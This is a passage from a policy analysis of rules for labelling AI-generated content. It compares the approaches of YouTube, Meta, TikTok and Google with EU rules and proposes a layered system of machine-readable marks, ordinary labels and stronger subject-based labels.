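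A publisher challenging the rule would still have serious arguments. European judges also give the strongest protection to political speech and debate on matters of public interest, so the duty falls on the speech that governments have least room to restrict. Experiments show that an AI label can make readers doubt accurate articles, so the burden goes beyond printing a short notice. A small publisher might also be unable to foresee when the duty applies, because the European Commission's catch-all covers any "relevant subject of public debate". The Court of Justice isn't bound by the Commission's guidelines, so it could answer that objection by reading the category more narrowly and leaving the rule in place.

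## Can the approaches be combined?

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so an American platform can treat an election video differently from a cooking video without having to justify the difference in court. Several platforms have combined a realism test with a subject test, although YouTube dropped its subject test in 2026.

### What the platforms do

YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, in force in April 2026, required creators to disclose realistic content that they had altered or generated. The notice normally appeared in the expanded description, which viewers see only if they open it. For subjects such as elections, ongoing conflicts, natural disasters, finance and health, a more prominent label could also appear in the video player. YouTube explained that information on these subjects can greatly affect people's safety, money and well-being.

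In May 2026 YouTube made the label for all photorealistic AI content more visible. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, it now appears directly below the player, or on the picture itself in Shorts, the site's short videos. Animated or slightly altered content still has its notice in the description. YouTube presented the change as a simplification. A fake hospital scene is labelled about as prominently as before, but an AI-generated surfer in a travel video now gets the same label, so viewers can no longer tell from the label that the hospital scene matters more.

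YouTube's current rule, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, applies only to AI, while the old rule covered realistic changes made with any editing tool. A speech slowed down in ordinary software therefore apparently needs no disclosure. Creators answer one yes-or-no question when they upload a video. YouTube can also add the label on its own if it detects AI or finds data about the file's origin in the standard format set by C2PA, an industry coalition.

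Meta still considers the subject matter, but only through manual review. Its ordinary "AI info" label goes on content that users declare or that its software recognises. Users must declare realistic video and audio but not images, which get a label only if the file contains a signal that AI made the image. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta can put a stronger label on realistic media that is very likely to deceive people about "a matter of public importance". This label has two versions, "High Risk AI" and "High Risk", and the second can go on fakes made with ordinary software.

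The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains that only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the stronger label, after a human review. In June 2025 a Facebook page that posed as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". It had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta's policy teams looked at the video only after the Board chose the case, and decided it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board overruled them. It also found several other versions on Meta's platforms weeks later, none of them labelled.

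Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta said in May 2026 it was still assessing whether it could use the stronger label more often. Users also can't easily predict when the label applies. In a February 2026 update to its *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta committed to explaining "public importance" in its internal guidance but not in its public rules.

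TikTok uses the subject to decide whether content may stay up. Its full rules, included in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), require a label on realistic scenes or people that users made with AI or edited significantly. Significant editing includes cutting phrases to change their meaning and changing a clip's speed, so the rule would cover the slowed-down Harris speech and the Gandhi speech with the missing "not". But TikTok bans such content, even with a label, if it misleads people about a matter of public importance. Its examples include fake news reports, invented disasters and endorsements that a public figure never gave.

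Google's rule for election ads, introduced in November 2023, depended first on the ad's subject. It required verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic material that gave a false picture of real or realistic-looking people or events, unless the material made no difference to the ad's claims. The rule did not cover the same clip in a shoe ad.

| Platform | What triggers the ordinary label | What the subject changes |
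|---|---|---|
| YouTube, until May 2026 | realism | the label could move into the video player |
| YouTube, since May 2026 | realism | nothing |
| Meta | realism for video and audio, signals in the file for images | staff can add a stronger label |
| TikTok | realism | misleading content is banned |
| Google, election ads | realism | the duty applies only to election ads |

### How often the labels appear

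TikTok (2025) reported that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. ChannelX (2026), a trade news site, put the total at more than 3 billion by July 2026. These figures don't show what share of AI videos had a label, because nobody knows how many AI videos TikTok carries.

Independent evidence is limited and less favorable. The Oversight Board cites a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools contained C2PA data and received proper labels. These should be the easiest cases, because Meta controls both the generator and the platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited four platforms and found labels on a third of deepfakes. Neither study measured how often Meta's stronger label appears, but the Board says the review that leads to it is infrequent.

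Judging by Meta's figures, people rarely look beyond the label itself. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted about 1.4 trillion views of "AI info" labels on Facebook and Instagram and about 86 million clicks or similar actions on them, or about one for every 16,000 views. Information that viewers have to open, such as a note in a menu or an expanded description, probably reaches very few of them.

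### A layered design

Google's rule and most of the laws use their tests as filters, so content that fails any test needs no notice. A layered design uses the same tests to decide how strong the notice should be:

- Everything that an AI system generates gets a machine-readable mark.
- Content that people could mistake for a real recording also gets an ordinary visible label.
- If its subject raises the stakes, as health, elections or war do, the label is stronger.

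A stronger label for certain subjects could be larger, stay on screen longer or include a warning. No law combines such a label with a mark and an ordinary label. The EU comes closest, since one file may need both a mark and a label, but subject matter affects its disclosure duties only for text, which has no ordinary label to strengthen.

Meta's experience in 2024 shows why the mark shouldn't automatically produce a visible label. The company began putting "Made with AI" on images whose files contained an AI signal. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* reports that even minor edits triggered the label, which surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and now puts the notice in a menu if AI only modified the content.

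The amount of editing isn't a good test for a visible label either. Tech Policy Press points out that a deepfake of President Biden cursing at his opponents could mislead people just as badly if only one word were generated. Whether viewers would be misled matters more, and a mark can't record that.

### A synthetic doctor at each layer

Suppose a company uses an AI generator to make a video of a nonexistent doctor recommending its supplement for joint pain, then posts the video on several platforms.

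The generator's provider embeds a mark in the file. This requires nothing from the supplement company, which is the main reason to put a duty on the provider. A platform that reads the mark can label the video even if the company does not disclose that it used AI. If the company used a tool that adds no mark, or removed the mark before posting, the platform has to rely on its own detection.

The video then needs an ordinary label because she looks like a real person. In the EU the company would have to add one even if it operates from abroad, since the European Commission's guidelines cover foreign deployers who post deep fakes on the open internet. YouTube would probably treat the video as a realistic scene that never happened. On Meta the company would have to declare the video but not a still picture of the same doctor. If it made a paid ad with Meta's own tools, Meta (2025) would put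 the label next to "Sponsored", visible without opening a menu. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025) requires a label or clear disclaimer on such an ad, and TikTok rejects or restricts ads that lack one.

Finally, the health claim calls for a stronger label. It might stay next to the doctor for as long as she is on screen, as South Korea requires for its "virtual figure" label, and state that she isn't a real doctor. That is more useful to a buyer than "AI info", which could mean that AI only improved the lighting. None of the three platforms adds such a label automatically. YouTube dropped its health label, and Meta would need an employee to decide that a joint-pain ad is a matter of public importance.

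A stronger label doesn't make the advice true. TikTok separately bars ads that claim to cure incurable diseases and forbids users from posing as a fake person to mislead others, so it could remove this doctor no matter how well the company had labelled her.

### What a wrong guess about the subject costs

The main argument for the layered design is that it makes mistakes in classifying content by subject less serious. If software files the supplement video under "lifestyle", a rule limited to health requires no label, while the layered design still requires the ordinary label and drops only the stronger one.

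The table gives a rough estimate of the difference, based on experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. It shows the average drop in belief across all realistic health fakes, depending on the share that the software recognises as being about health. The estimate uses the drop of 0.14 standard deviations they measured for "AI-generated" alone as the effect of the ordinary label, and the 0.34 they measured for a label that also warned viewers as the effect of the stronger one.

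| Health fakes recognised | Rule limited to health | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The ordinary label adds almost nothing for health fakes when the classifier is good, but provides nearly all the benefit when the classifier is as poor as Facebook's was at catching undeclared political ads. The two effects come from separate experiments, and the table assumes that the platform knows AI made every fake. If the platform recognises only a third of them, all the figures fall by two-thirds, but the comparison between the columns stays the same.

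In the layered design, the ordinary label also goes on every realistic holiday scene and every accurate news story with an AI illustration, which reduces trust in accurate content. In return, the design protects against classification errors. A narrow rule with a very good classifier would avoid most of this loss of trust.

The argument also depends on the subject changing only the label. TikTok's version doesn't meet this condition, because a wrong guess can lead to removal. While TikTok is unsure whether realistic content is AI-made, it also keeps that content out of its main feed if it concerns a matter of public importance and could mislead people. Genuine earthquake footage could therefore lose its audience in the first few hours, when people need it most.

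### Where the design runs into trouble

Three kinds of notice are harder to understand than one. The Oversight Board found that the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels was in the Board's own decisions. Also, if serious fakes usually have a warning, viewers may assume that the platform has checked a health fake with only the ordinary label and found it harmless. This would be a new form of the implied authenticity effect, and none of the experiments on labels tested it. YouTube avoids this problem by using a single format.

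A platform can handle most of the complexity by asking creators one question about AI use and letting software choose the label. Publishers with their own websites don't have this help. A local news site with two employees would have to decide for each AI illustration whether it could pass for a photograph and whether its subject calls for the stronger label. The easiest safe policy is to put the stronger label on everything, which would make it meaningless. A legislature could let small publishers use one standard label, but some of their health and election content would then carry weaker warnings.

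Labels also have to stay with content when it is distributed. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep them visible, for example through contracts with distributors. A broadcaster can negotiate such a contract, but a two-person news site can't negotiate one with Instagram.

Marks depend even more on the platforms. The Oversight Board notes that not all AI tools attach the metadata that Meta needs and that users can easily remove it. Because re-uploading and editing can remove labels, TikTok added an invisible watermark to content made with its own tools. Only TikTok can read it, so it doesn't help when a TikTok video turns up on Facebook, as the Haifa video apparently did. China requires platforms to preserve marks, and California will from 2027, but the EU only encourages them to do so.

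If an American legislature required the stronger label by law, it would again be singling out a subject. Courts would probably accept that for the supplement ad, but not readily for a political video.

Written text fits the design worst, because a realism test doesn't work for it and there is no ordinary label to fall back on. If software fails to recognise an AI-written article on diets as a health text, readers see no label. Platform rules don't fill this gap. TikTok's definition of AI-generated content covers images, video and audio but not text, and Meta's duty to declare covers only video and audio. YouTube exempts scripts, so a real person can read out AI-written medical advice without disclosing it.

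### Two triggers that need neither subject nor realism

A legislature could instead require a label on AI content about any subject, unless a person has reviewed the content and somebody takes public responsibility for it. AB 3030 and the EU's text rule have exemptions based on human review, but they cover only certain subjects. A rule covering every subject would work for text, and nobody would have to decide whether a football club's ticket prices are a matter of public interest.

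Review protects people against unnoticed mistakes, but it does little against deliberate deception, because a deceiver has usually checked the fake carefully. If reviewed content were exempt from labeling, the supplement company's fake doctor would need no label, since the company has watched her many times and puts its own name on the bottle. Ken Paxton's ad with the invented Talarico speech would also be exempt, because his campaign had presumably approved it. Platforms can't see whether anyone reviewed a post, so they would have to rely on the publisher's word.

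The other alternative is to require a label when AI content impersonates a real person. Impersonation is central to many of the worst cases, including the cloned Biden call and the Arup fraud. The person impersonated can also complain, since they usually know whether the recording is genuine. YouTube's list of what creators must disclose begins with content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't.

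Consent complicates this test. A chief executive may have approved an avatar that congratulates the staff, but a platform can't tell that from the video. If her consent removes the duty to disclose, viewers may still believe that she spoke, and if it doesn't, the rule covers harmless videos again. Without consent, a label may be too weak a remedy, as it is for fake nudes. TikTok bans AI likenesses of private individuals without their consent, even if they are labelled. The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Senate in September 2024, would similarly have restricted the copying itself instead of requiring a notice.

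The next table applies both triggers and the layered design to the six items used earlier to compare five existing rules.

| Item | Label unless reviewed | Label if it impersonates someone | Layered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned candidate says stay home | label | label | stronger label |
| Synthetic doctor sells supplements | none | none | stronger label |
| Photorealistic travel picture | none | none | ordinary label |
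| Unreviewed AI article on diets | label | none | label only if software recognises the subject |
| Cartoon attacks a senator | none | none | mark only |
| Cloned relative in a scam call | label | label | ordinary label |

The review test would require labels on the calls from the cloned candidate and the cloned relative because nobody takes public responsibility for them. The people behind the calls would ignore any labeling duty, so the diet article is the only item that either alternative would be likely to get labeled. Neither alternative covers the synthetic doctor, which impersonates nobody, even though its maker is the kind of business a regulator can find. Neither would cover a video like the one from Haifa if a named outlet had approved it, since it showed buildings and smoke but no identifiable person.

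The review and impersonation triggers could still improve the layered design. Whether text needs a label could depend on whether it has been reviewed, which would fill the gap that the realism test leaves for text. Impersonation could justify the stronger label whatever the subject, so an AI clone of a bank executive would get one even if the software had no category for banking.
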